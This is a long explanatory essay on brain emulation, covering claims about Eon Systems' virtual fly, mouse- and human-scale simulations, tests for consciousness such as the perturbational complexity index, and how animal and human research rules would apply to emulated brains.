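Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, has since connected this model to a simulated body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, said that the "uploaded fly" achieves 91 per cent behavioural accuracy, according to torre.news' *Scientists complete first-ever ‘virtual brain upload’*. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reported that the earlier model had predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy.

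The 91 per cent figure comes from the 2024 study, which did not simulate a fly's behaviour. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91 per cent agreed. A typical prediction was that a certain neuron would respond to water, or that flies would extend the proboscis less often if researchers silenced that neuron. The figure therefore measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions about parts of two circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae, not how much of a fly's behaviour the model can reproduce.

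In their largest experiment, Shiu and colleagues switched on each of 106 types of neuron in the model, then did the same in living flies genetically modified so that light would activate the chosen cells. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them did make the flies extend the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them also made the flies extend it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Shiu and colleagues don't report an overall accuracy of 95 per cent, and this result is the closest match to that figure.

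This result is less impressive than it sounds, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. Only 14 of the 106 types made the flies extend it, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. Excluding this experiment, 84 per cent of the model's predictions were correct.

Other results are better evidence that the model captures something real. With the correct wiring, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation, but when Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100. Earlier work suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, named after the receptor Ir94e, attracted flies to salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop it when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

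The model's failures help show which omissions matter for feeding. A cell type called Usnea had no role in the model, but living flies need it to respond normally to sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene that the cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. Another cell type, Phantom, probably works by inhibiting a neuron that would otherwise suppress feeding. That neuron is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it has no effect. Experimenters can find omissions like these because they can see whether a fly extends its proboscis, but they have no comparable measurement for experience.

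### Eon's simulated body

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes what the company added in March 2026. Its engineers, who include Philip Shiu, combined the 2024 brain model with a published model of the fly's visual system and with NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, in four steps:

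1. Virtual food or dust touches the body, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads from those neurons.
3. The program reads the firing of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands, such as to turn, walk faster or groom.
4. Separate controllers convert each command into movements of the joints, which change what the fly touches next.

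In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off itself, walks on and begins to eat. Futurism reported that co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the first closed loop from perception to action in a whole-brain emulation. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and hoped to eventually simulate a human one.

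Eon's engineers say they chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the embodied fly's body, and that the controllers moving its legs had learned to walk by imitating real flies. Most of the skill in the fly's walking therefore comes from outside the simulated brain. Andregg's statement that the fly needed "no hand-tuning, no additional learning algorithms" is nearly true of the 2024 brain model, which had one adjusted number, but not of the embodied fly. The engineers compare their method to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and they used only a handful. They also call the visual input somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does.

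When The Decoder covered the announcement, Eon had published code for the brain model, most of it already public, but not for the connection between brain and body. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Without more details from Eon, he couldn't tell whether its model was any more accurate than a random one.

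Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They connected a simulated fly body to a model of the roundworm's nervous system, which has about 300 neurons and evolved to move a legless animal. They trained an artificial network, by rewarding it for good results, to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into signals for the fly's leg muscles. Their "digital sphinx" walked too. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should use controls like this and ask whether a randomly wired brain could produce the same behaviour.

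Shiu conceded much of this. He told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning, whereas the company's account mentions imitation learning. The two can overlap, and the criticism applies to both, because each gives the body skills that the brain model doesn't have.

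The sphinx doesn't undermine the 2024 results, because Shiu and colleagues had run that control when they shuffled the connections. But it shows that walking in a simulated body is almost no evidence about the brain attached to it. This matters for Birch's test, which makes a complete emulation of an insect a sentience candidate if it behaves in the ways that made us take the insect seriously as a candidate. A fly that grooms because a program has converted one signal into a ready-made grooming movement doesn't clearly pass. Anyone who pitied Eon's fly because it walked so naturally would mostly be responding to the controllers.

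### What the fly lacks

Several things that shape a living fly's behaviour are missing from both versions of the simulation:

- Neuromodulators. Dopamine and serotonin can change how whole circuits respond, but the model treats the neurons that release them as ordinary excitatory neurons.
- Plasticity. The connection strengths never change, so the fly can't learn that a smell comes before an electric shock.
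- Internal state. Hunger, arousal and recent experience alter how a real fly reacts to sugar. The simulated brain has no hunger, and its response depends only on the input.
- Hormones. These carry slow signals between the body and the brain, and Eon's simulated body has no organs to produce them.
- Glia. The model contains only neurons.

The model also ignores the shapes of the neurons and the direct electrical links between them, which the microscope images don't show.

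These omissions aren't equally good evidence that the fly feels nothing. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories but can still feel pain, so a lack of plasticity seems unlikely to settle the matter, especially in a one-second run. The missing internal states are stronger evidence. On Seth's account, emotions feel good or bad because they help keep a body alive. The simulated fly has nothing to regulate, and sugar does it no good. A bitter taste does reduce MN9's firing, a very simple form of aversion. But the fly can't become more wary of bitter food, and eating doesn't otherwise leave it better or worse off.

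From this list, a functionalist could reasonably conclude that the simulation lacks too much of a fly's organization for its feelings to be a practical concern. The main reasons would be the silent network and the missing internal states, and the glia would hardly matter.

### Simulations on the scale of a mouse or a human

Simulations of mammal brains are much larger. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced, in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, that it and its Japanese partners had simulated an entire mouse cortex, with 86 regions, on the Fugaku supercomputer. According to the project page for Neulite, the software that ran the simulation, the model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that the computer took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model neurons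 are perisomatic, meaning that the ion channels responsible for spikes are near the cell body and the branches carry signals passively.

The researchers took cell properties and connections from the institute's databases, so the simulation isn't a copy of any one mouse's brain. Arkhipov says it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, among other things. He thinks Fugaku could run a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but making it realistic would require far more experimental data.

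A group that includes Markus Diesmann, of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, hopes to reach human scale on JUPITER, a newer supercomputer. Tangermann writes that the team has demonstrated that such a network could run there, but *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the plan, makes a more modest claim. The largest network the researchers simulated had 230.4 million point neurons and ran on a different computer, Leonardo, in Italy. To estimate what larger machines could do, they had four processors build their share of a bigger network without simulating any activity in it. From the memory this took, they projected that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

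Earlier projects also made headlines for their size. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) described a run on 147,456 processors, and its headline also listed "all of the cat brain" as simulated. Quartz's *Why we're a long way from computers that really work* called the 2013 German and Japanese simulation on Japan's K computer an artificial "1% brain".

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail and wiring | What the researchers ran |
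|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 (Shiu and colleagues) | 127,400 | About 50 million | Point neurons, connectome of one fly | One-second runs, about 300 times slower than real time on one processor thread |
| Visual areas of the macaque cortex (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Point neurons, a 1 mm² patch of each of 32 areas | About 15 times slower than real time |
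| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 (Neulite, GeekWire) | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron, wiring drawn from databases | Up to 32 times slower than real time |
| Leonardo test network, 2025 (Golosio and colleagues) | 230.4 million | 2.59 trillion | Point neurons, random wiring | A full run on 1,024 graphics processors |
| K computer, 2013 (Quartz for the speed) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Simplified neurons | 2,400 times slower than real time |
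| Digital Brain (Golosio and colleagues) | Up to 10 billion | Not stored individually | Simplified neurons | Runs on thousands of graphics processors |
| Plan for JUPITER (Golosio and colleagues) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons, random wiring | Nothing yet at this size |

The ranking depends on what one counts. Leonardo's network has about 25 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex simulation and 100 times as many synapses. But if each mouse neuron has even 200 compartments, the mouse simulation computes 1.8 billion voltages, nearly eight times as many as Leonardo's. The fly model is by far the smallest in the table but the only one with the wiring of an individual animal.

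Wiring matters more than one would guess from these totals. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the fly model's connections, keeping every neuron and the overall distribution of connection strengths, the response to sugar nearly always disappeared. Leonardo's network is wired at random. It has 1,800 times as many neurons as the fly model, but it was built to test the software and doesn't reproduce any animal's brain, so its size alone is not a reason to worry about it more than about the fly model.

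A large number of neurons might still be necessary but far from sufficient for human-like experience. Diesmann told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones, and a model of a few thousand neurons couldn't have the organization of a human cortex, however well it was wired.

### The main obstacles to better models

Zanichelli, Schons, Shiu, Arkhipov and a colleague (2025) surveyed the whole field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical review that leaves ethics aside. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. For simulations as large as a mammal's brain, they say, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of the links between processors, rather than the speed of calculation. A computer has to store information about every synapse and deliver every spike to thousands of other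 neurons, many on different chips. Even at one byte per synapse, the network planned for JUPITER would need 100 terabytes of memory.

They regard the lack of data as a more basic problem. To build an emulation, researchers need to know how the neurons connect and how each one behaves, preferably in the same animal. Such paired data are extremely rare. No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even a perfect recording might not be enough, because different model settings can produce the same activity. To choose between them, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch what changes.

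Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original roundworm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. It could cost more, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so people spend longer correcting the computer's tracing errors. This makes Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years look very optimistic, unless the company means something much less faithful than a copy of one mouse's brain.

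Zanichelli and colleagues also say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Electrical links between neurons, particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators might each be essential or make little difference. They propose to find out by collecting very complete data on roundworms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, then testing which details improve a model.

### How crude is too crude

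This ignorance weakens the claim that concern is premature. If nobody knows which details a model needs even to behave like a brain, a list of missing details can't by itself show that the model feels nothing. Every model leaves something out, so someone could call any model too crude, including one that suffered.

The crudeness of a simulation matters mainly to people who think functionalism is or might be right, because the other main views count against experience in any program on a conventional computer, however detailed. Anyone who argues from crudeness needs to say which missing features disrupt the organization that experience depends on.

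An example with invented numbers shows how much a simulation must leave out before the chance that it has experiences becomes negligible. Suppose a modeller gives each of the five items missing from the fly model (neuromodulators, plasticity, internal state, hormones and glia) an even chance of being essential to experience, independently of the others. The chance that none is essential is then 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If she also gives functionalism a 25 per cent chance of being right, the chance that the simulation has experiences is a little under 1 per cent. She should lower this further if she doubts that living flies feel anything, or that the rest of the model is accurate enough. But it would take about 20 independent omissions to reduce the chance that none is essential to one in a million. In practice the five items overlap, since hormones affect neurons partly by changing the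 animal's internal state, so together they lower the chance less than five independent items would.

The modeller could instead name one omission that she thinks is almost certainly decisive. She might say that a brain in which more than 99 per cent of the neurons never fire can't be conscious. I think that is a good reason to dismiss the fly model, and a much stronger one than the length of the list. But the same reason doesn't apply to Blue Brain's successor model, which receives random electrical noise that stands in for the rest of the brain, or to the Allen Institute's mouse cortex, which simulates a brain at rest. She has to find another reason to dismiss those models or take the question more seriously.

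Modellers who think today's simulations are too crude should say what would change their minds before they build the next one. The research that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend would add the missing details to models of flies and fish one at a time, and no single addition is likely to seem like a reason to reconsider. A laboratory could decide in advance, for example, to reconsider once its model of an insect, fish or mammal stays active without outside stimulation, responds differently when it is hungry or injured, and learns to avoid what has harmed it. Other researchers might find this threshold too strict or too lax, but they could check whether a model had met it.

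## Whether experience in a simulation would serve science, and whether it could be detected

Most people who build brain simulations want to understand or treat living brains. Yadin Dudai, a neuroscientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science, and Kathinka Evers, a philosopher at Uppsala University, both worked in the Human Brain Project. In their 2014 *Neuron* paper, *To Simulate or Not to Simulate*, they argued that scientists with this aim must simulate the brain as an "experienced brain".

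According to Technology Networks' *Brain simulation raises questions*, Dudai and Evers's point about experience is that a brain is always the result of what its owner has lived through, not that it feels something. Much of that history is the brain's interaction with the rest of the body and the person's interaction with other people. Segerdahl (2014), a colleague of Evers, reports her view that a simulation is too limited unless it allows for an environment that constantly changes the brain. To simulate a grieving person, for example, a laboratory might need to simulate a body that loses sleep and a family with someone missing.

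This requirement is too strong for some purposes. Blue Brain's patch of rat cortex had no body and no past, but it responded to a simulated whisker flick roughly as living tissue does. An emulation made from a scan of one person's brain would start with that person's history if the scan captured the synapses that store memories, so it would need a body and company only from then on. The requirement is much more convincing for research on memory, personality and mental illness, which depend on what has happened to someone.

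Dudai and Evers say that whether such a simulation would be conscious depends on whether consciousness needs biological matter. They say the view that it doesn't is very hypothetical.

### A model of depression or a patient

Dudai and Evers raise the question of experience in connection with depression, which presents a dilemma. Feeling hopeless is part of the illness, so a simulation that felt nothing might be a poor model, since it would seem to leave out what the researchers most want to understand. But if it did feel hopeless, it would be a patient whom the researchers had made ill. According to *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, the designers and builders of a conscious artefact are to blame for whatever it suffers.

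Better models of depression would be valuable. IAI's *Neuroscience needs a new paradigm* points out that antidepressants don't work for half the people who try them, and that scientists still don't know what happens in the brain during a depressive episode.

Most scientific models don't share the property they model, although the first half of the dilemma assumes that a good model must. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette describes simulations built from measurements as "virtual experiments", which researchers use when real ones would be impractical. He compares them with physicists' simulations of nuclear explosions, which are useful partly because they don't produce a real explosion.

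A model needs to include a property only if that property affects what researchers want to predict. Suppose they want to know whether a new drug will help depressed people sleep, eat and return to work. If the physical processes in the model determine when its neurons fire, it will make the same predictions whether or not it feels anything, including predictions of what patients say about their mood. When the simulated patient says "I feel better", researchers can expect real patients to say so too, and usually to mean it.

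The one exception is if experience itself changes how neurons fire in a way that no physical equation describes, as some dualists believe. An unfeeling simulation would then model depressed people inaccurately, and researchers could discover the errors by comparing it with patients. Otherwise, an unfeeling simulation could be an excellent model of depression. Researchers would still have to learn from living people which brain activity goes with feeling hopeless, but they could then use that knowledge to interpret the model.

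The second half of the dilemma is harder to avoid, for the same reason that an accurate emulated rat might suffer like a live one. Researchers might be unable to get their predictions without making the simulated person suffer, even if they had no need for the suffering itself. Evers's requirement makes this worse, because a laboratory studying depression after a bereavement might have to put the simulated person through a bereavement.

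A model of a single synapse would avoid the problem and could show how a drug changes serotonin release, but researchers couldn't use it to predict whether a patient's mood will improve.

### Simulating patients who may not be conscious

For some patients, the medical question is whether they have any experience. *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness* (Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers, 2018) discusses people in a coma, in a vegetative state (awake but showing no awareness) or in a minimally conscious state (showing slight or intermittent awareness). Doctors often find it very hard to tell the last two apart.

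Farisco and colleagues think simulations could help because researchers can measure everything in a model, change any part of it and repeat the experiment. They suggest several uses:

- A simulation could fill gaps in the data when scanning a patient would be technically or ethically difficult.
- Doctors could use it to predict how a disorder will develop.
- They could compare the effects of different drugs on molecules, neurons and synapses before treating anyone.
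- Researchers could expose fewer patients to the risks of taking part in studies.

These are proposals, and Farisco and colleagues don't describe a simulation improving any patient's treatment. In an earlier post on Uppsala's Ethics Blog, Farisco had doubted that a general brain simulation would be much use in the clinic, because it could lose the particular features of a patient's brain. In the 2018 article, he and his colleagues argue that a simulation of a typical brain could still help doctors infer things about individual ones. This seems most plausible for drugs that affect most brains in similar ways. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have damage in different places, and a simulation of a typical brain can't show a doctor which connections a particular patient has lost.

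Farisco and colleagues think computers can realistically simulate the neural correlates of consciousness that researchers have identified. These correlates are roughly the smallest set of brain activity that is enough for a person to be conscious, or to be conscious of a particular thing. But Farisco and colleagues say that simulating them is "not the same as simulating consciousness". On this view, a simulation of someone seeing a face would reproduce what the brain does but not the experience of seeing.

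Farisco and colleagues draw one of their reasons from a brain-scanning test. A patient diagnosed as unresponsive showed brain activity like that of healthy people, while many patients who were plainly conscious failed the same test. From these results they infer that consciousness is too complex to reduce to neural correlates. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a conscious patient might fail if she was drowsy or had misunderstood the instructions. The result may show only that the test misses some conscious people. Their philosophical argument is better. A correlation doesn't explain itself, and even a dualist can accept that certain brain activity always accompanies experience.

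They nevertheless conclude that simulating consciousness with large-scale brain models seems possible in principle, once scientists have better mathematics and a better theory. They don't make clear whether such a model would have experiences or only help explain how people have them.

The difference would matter most if a simulated treatment succeeded. An accurate simulation of a patient in a deep coma would give functionalists little reason to worry, since the patient presumably feels nothing. But suppose researchers test simulated drugs on the model and one restores the activity of a waking brain. If functionalism is right and the model is complete enough, they have woken someone up, perhaps in a simulated body with severe injuries. A cautious laboratory would decide how to respond to that outcome before testing any drugs.

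### Why a match with the brain is weak evidence

To avoid accidentally creating a conscious being, a laboratory would need some way to tell whether a simulation was conscious. *Indicators and criteria of consciousness* (2022), an article about unresponsive patients, calls every judgement that someone else is conscious an inference, because nobody can observe another being's experience directly.

We infer that animals have experience from their similarity to us. Tononi and Koch note that only an expert with a microscope can tell a grain-sized piece of mouse cortex from a human one. Trained macaques also press buttons in visual tests much as human volunteers do, and can signal that they saw nothing. Mice and macaques resemble us because we share ancestors, not because anyone designed them to, and it is reasonable to think that they inherited a capacity for experience along with the brains and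 behaviour that accompany it in us.

A simulation resembles a brain because its builders copied one. When a simulated cortex produces the rhythms of a waking brain, this shows that the modellers did their work well. It adds little evidence that the simulation has experience, just as a witness's statement adds little support to another witness's if he read the other's first.

Blue Brain's success with the whisker experiment was evidence that its copy was accurate. But biological naturalists and functionalists would both expect an accurate copy to respond like the tissue. The result therefore gives neither group a reason to change their minds about experience, even if the modellers didn't program each response individually.

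*Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* similarly argues that we couldn't be certain an artificial system was conscious even if its computations and behaviour were identical to those of a living one. It suggests that the true challenge will be whether people accept such a system as conscious. But acceptance is a poor guide to consciousness, since people would probably accept a crude simulated puppy long before an accurate simulated fish.

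### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors have a measure of consciousness that doesn't depend on what a patient says or does. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) puts a number on how widespread and varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. They send magnetic pulses into the brain through the skull and record the response with electrodes on the scalp.
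2. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex responded, and when. It makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, writing 1 where activity rose clearly above its usual level and 0 everywhere else.
3. A compression program counts how many different pieces it needs to build the table. For example, it needs two pieces for 0000000000000000, three for 0101010101010101 and seven for 0110100111000101.
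4. The researchers adjust this count for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s.

The formula is

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

where c is the number of pieces and L is the number of entries in the table. H is 1 if half the entries are 1s, and gets closer to zero as the proportions become more uneven. A table with 16,384 entries, half of them 1s, that needed 600 pieces would give 600 × 14 ÷ 16,384, or about 0.51. A random table would score close to 1.

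Researchers set the cut-off score for consciousness by testing people whose state they already knew, mainly from what those people reported. They could then apply it to patients who couldn't report anything. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (Pennartz, Farisco and Evers, 2019) includes this kind of measurement among the promising ways to assess such patients.

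A laboratory could also calculate the index for a simulated mouse cortex. Instead of using a magnet, it would add a brief current to some of the model neurons, and could read the response directly from the voltages in memory. An accurate simulation of a waking cortex would produce a complex response and a high score. If the modellers changed its settings to imitate deep sleep, the score would fall. In both states, an accurate simulation would score about the same as the real cortex.

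Even a recording could score high on the index. Suppose the laboratory saves every voltage from the first test and plays the file back. The table will be identical, so the index will be too, although no neuron in the recording affects any other. Few functionalists would think the recording was conscious. The laboratory could identify the recording by stimulating a different group of neurons, since a recording can't respond to anything new. But this wouldn't distinguish a simulation with experience from one that responded in all the same ways without it.

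The index is even less suitable for this purpose under integrated information theory, the theory behind it. Someone who accepts the theory would trust a high score from a patient but ignore the same score from a simulation on an ordinary computer.

The index can still tell a laboratory something. The director in the earlier example put the chance of experience at one in eight, by giving functionalism a 25 per cent chance and her emulation a 50 per cent chance of being complete. Suppose that a complete emulation would get a high score 95 per cent of the time, and an incomplete one 20 per cent of the time (both figures are invented). After a high score, the chance that the emulation is complete rises from 50 per cent to

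(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.83.

The chance of experience rises to 0.25 × 0.83, or about 21 per cent. Other tests of the same kind could raise it further, but never above 25 per cent, because they only test how well the emulation works, not whether working like a brain is enough for experience. A low score would be more useful to her, because it would suggest that the emulation doesn't work like a waking brain and would reduce the chance of experience to about 1.5 per cent.

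### Six indicators of consciousness

Pennartz and colleagues want to assess beings that can't describe their experience. They think consciousness gives an animal an overall picture of its body and surroundings, which helps it to make complex decisions. From this they derive six indicators:

- Goal-directed behaviour and learning. If a rat has eaten its fill of one food, it soon stops pressing the lever that delivers it. A rat that pressed only from habit would carry on.
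- Brain anatomy and physiology. In mammals, the animal has a cortex and thalamus like ours, with similar changes between waking and deep sleep.
- Perception and judgements about it. Some monkeys with damage to the visual cortex can point to a light correctly, but press a button to say that they didn't see it. An animal that can make such judgements reveals more than one that only reacts to the light.
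- Episodic memory. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where they hid it and how long ago.
- Illusions. If someone strokes a mouse's tail and a rubber tail at the same time and then grabs the rubber one, the mouse reacts as if the tail were its own.
- Behaviour in space. Healthy animals treat fixed objects as staying in place. A monkey called Helen, who had lost nearly all of her primary visual cortex, tried again and again to pick up the same piece of tape from the floor.

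None of these indicators proves consciousness, since for each one, Pennartz and colleagues say, someone could probably devise a mechanism that did the same thing without being conscious. They therefore look at how well the indicators agree, much as doctors combine several simple tests to assess a patient in a coma. This way, they find a fairly strong case for consciousness in rodents and birds, and a stronger one in monkeys.

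Pennartz and colleagues are stricter with machines, for two reasons. Engineers may have programmed the behaviour in advance, as with Honda's robot Asimo, which kicked a football into a goal in the same way at every show. A machine with very fast processors might also solve problems by checking objects one at a time, without forming an overall picture. They would therefore watch a machine for a long time in changing surroundings to see whether it could improvise. Their example of improvisation from nature is a group of orcas that work together to make waves and wash a seal off the ice.

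Neither reason counts against a faithful emulation of a mouse. Nobody would have programmed its behaviour in advance, and it would solve problems by the same steps as the mouse. If a mouse forms an overall picture of its surroundings, the emulation would have the same organization that allows the mouse to do so. Observed over a long period, it should do as well as a living mouse on all the behavioural indicators.

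The anatomical indicator is harder to apply. A functionalist can say the emulation has a thalamus because part of the model does what a thalamus does, while a biological naturalist will say it has only a description of one. We would have to settle whether biological matter is necessary for experience before we could decide whether the emulation meets this indicator.

Agreement among the other indicators doesn't settle whether an emulation has experience either. In a living mouse, they suggest that its mind works somewhat like ours. Its brain is also made of the same kind of cells as ours, so little reason for doubt remains. When the same indicators agree in an emulation, they suggest that the program works like a mouse, which is enough for a functionalist but doesn't answer a biological naturalist's main objection.

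Most existing simulations couldn't attempt the behavioural tests. The Allen Institute's simulated mouse cortex has no body to press a lever with, and its synapses don't change, so it can't remember where food was hidden. Pennartz and colleagues warn that a being might be conscious without meeting their indicators, so failing the tests wouldn't prove that the simulated cortex feels nothing. A functionalist could still reasonably take the missing abilities as evidence that it has no experience.

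### Testing an emulation against the original

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025), both of the Carboncopies Foundation, propose tests specifically for human emulations. The tests would measure fidelity, meaning how closely an emulation matches the person it came from, so that engineers can decide which biological details are worth the resources they require.

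Some of the tests measure activity across the network, such as how often neurons fire, how regular the intervals between spikes are, and how closely different neurons fire together. These can reveal errors in the simulation itself. For example, if the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons may begin to fire together when they shouldn't. Linssen and Koene also include the complexity of the network's response to a stimulus. This kind of measurement helps doctors look for consciousness in hospital patients, but Linssen and Koene include it to check a copy against its original.

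In other tests, the emulated person would solve mazes, recall personal memories, retell stories and name the ink colour of words that spell a different colour. The emulation should match the original person's results, not get the highest score, so if the original person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation straight after the transfer, because living without a biological body might soon change its personality and goals. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, so the person would have to take the same tests beforehand.

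Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity, and they expect people to disagree about which tests to use and how close a match must be. The tests can't show that an emulation has experience, and Linssen and Koene don't offer them as proof of it. They assume that emulation is possible, set the debate about consciousness aside, and say that a simulated brain would experience sensations. They say that tests still have to be formulated for the capacities that might give an emulation moral status.

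Making fidelity the target could also hide the evidence people most want. Suppose an early emulation of a woman says, "I can name the colours, but I don't see anything." This might be true, or it might come from a fault in the language areas. Either way, the emulation doesn't match the original woman, who always said she saw colours, so engineers would adjust it until it said the same. If the first report was true, the adjustment might remove the only sign that visual experience was missing, but not restore the experience.

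Fidelity tests are more helpful when a laboratory has decided to treat an emulation as if it could feel. They can show what the emulation would be feeling if it felt anything. A virtual painkiller for an emulated rat, for example, should block the signals that a real painkiller blocks, and the rat should stop guarding its injured paw. If the signals continue, the painkiller isn't working, and the laboratory can correct the dose without knowing whether the rat feels pain.

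## Who oversees brain simulation, and what the rules cover

The rules on animal research apply to real animals, not emulated ones. A researcher in the European Union, or an American researcher with federal health funding, needs permission to injure a live mouse but would not need it to injure an emulated mouse.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) sets standards that every member state has to enforce. It covers live cephalopods, such as octopuses, and live vertebrates other than humans, including larvae that can feed themselves and mammal foetuses in the last third of their development. The directive therefore protects a zebrafish larva once it starts to feed, but not a fruit fly, whether alive or simulated.

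American law has more than one definition of an animal. The Public Health Service Policy governs research that federal health agencies conduct or support. It covers any live vertebrate that researchers use or intend to use, according to the National Institutes of Health's grant conditions (*4.1.1 Animal Welfare Requirements*). The Animal Welfare Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys and some other warm-blooded animals, dead or alive (*Title 7—Agriculture*, govinfo). A cat's preserved brain might come under the Act, but a program made from a scan of that brain would not.

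Since 2002 the Act has also excluded rats and mice bred for research. If a company paid for its own experiments on such mice, neither the Act nor the policy would protect the mice. Equal treatment would therefore not protect the company's emulated mice either. Birch criticises equal treatment for this reason.

The American rules on human research have a similar limit. Stanford's *Human Subject* quotes the federal definition of a human subject, which begins with "a living individual", and the Social Security Administration's version of the rule uses the same words. An investigator must also be collecting information or tissue from this individual, or working with private information that identifies them.

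The dying woman who lets a laboratory scan her brain is a human subject while she is alive, so an ethics committee would check that she had understood the risks and agreed to them. If the scan killed her, the committee would no longer have a living individual to protect, unless it counted the emulation as one. A functionalist might argue that it should, but the rule presumably wasn't written with such a case in mind.

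If the scanner left her alive, the emulation would be identifiable private information about her. The committee could stop the laboratory from publishing the emulation's memories, because they would also be hers, but the rule wouldn't require the committee to ask whether the emulation was in pain.

### A pain study on an emulated mouse

Suppose a laboratory in the EU wants to find out how nerve damage leads to lasting pain. It plans to cut a simulated nerve in an emulated mouse 5,000 times, with small variations, and to check the results on 40 live mice. It applies to a committee its government appointed to evaluate animal research.

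For the 40 live mice, the European Union's directive requires the committee to decide whether the research justifies using animals at all and whether fewer would be enough. The committee classifies the expected pain as mild, moderate or severe, with a separate category for animals that never wake from the anaesthetic, and then weighs the harm against the likely benefit. The laboratory must normally use anaesthesia for the operation and painkillers afterwards, unless they would defeat the purpose of the study. The committee can't approve severe pain that is likely to last and can't be relieved, except under a special safeguard clause. It normally has 40 working days to decide.

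The committee first asks whether the work uses a live animal. The 5,000 simulated operations do not, so the committee never weighs their harm against their benefit. They are excluded because the emulation is not a live animal, not because its pain is uncertain. For a real mouse, possible pain would be enough, since the directive applies to any use that *may* cause a live animal at least as much pain as a skilfully given injection.

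The emulation still counts in the laboratory's favour in the application. Under the directive, researchers must use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible, and they may not carry out an animal procedure if EU legislation recognises another way of getting the result. A conscientious committee might therefore ask whether the emulation could replace all 40 mice. That would serve the law's purpose if the emulation feels nothing, but if it feels what a mouse feels, the committee will have prevented 40 painful injuries and encouraged 5,000 simulated ones that hurt as much.

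A laboratory might not need project approval to kill the mouse whose brain it copies. The directive does not count killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues as a procedure, although it still requires a humane method. The laboratory would also need no project approval for what it did to the copy.

An American laboratory with an NIH grant would be treated in much the same way. Its institution's animal care committee would have to approve the work on the 40 live mice before the laboratory could begin it or charge its costs to the grant. The committee would not have to approve the work on the emulation. Basl, whom Chomanski quotes on this point, argues that researchers in artificial consciousness are less likely to consider the welfare of their subjects because nobody oversees the work on the subjects' behalf.

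### If the law covered emulations

Lawmakers can widen the scope of animal research law. The European Union included cephalopods in its law because of scientific evidence that they can feel pain, and late foetuses for a similar reason. It could also add faithful emulations of the animals the law already covers.

Evidence of pain would be harder to judge in a simulated brain than it was in the octopus, because a simulation is built to resemble an animal that can feel pain. Lawmakers would therefore need to act on a precautionary principle, such as Sandberg's or Birch's, without waiting for the kind of evidence that persuaded them about cephalopods.

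They would also have to rewrite some of the rules, because a program can be copied, paused and restored:

| Rule for a live mouse | Difficulty with an emulated mouse |
|---|---|
| Use as few animals as possible. | Are 5,000 runs from one saved file one mouse or 5,000? |
| Reuse an animal only after it has recovered, and normally not after severe pain. | A copy restored from an old file has no history of pain, so it would always qualify. |
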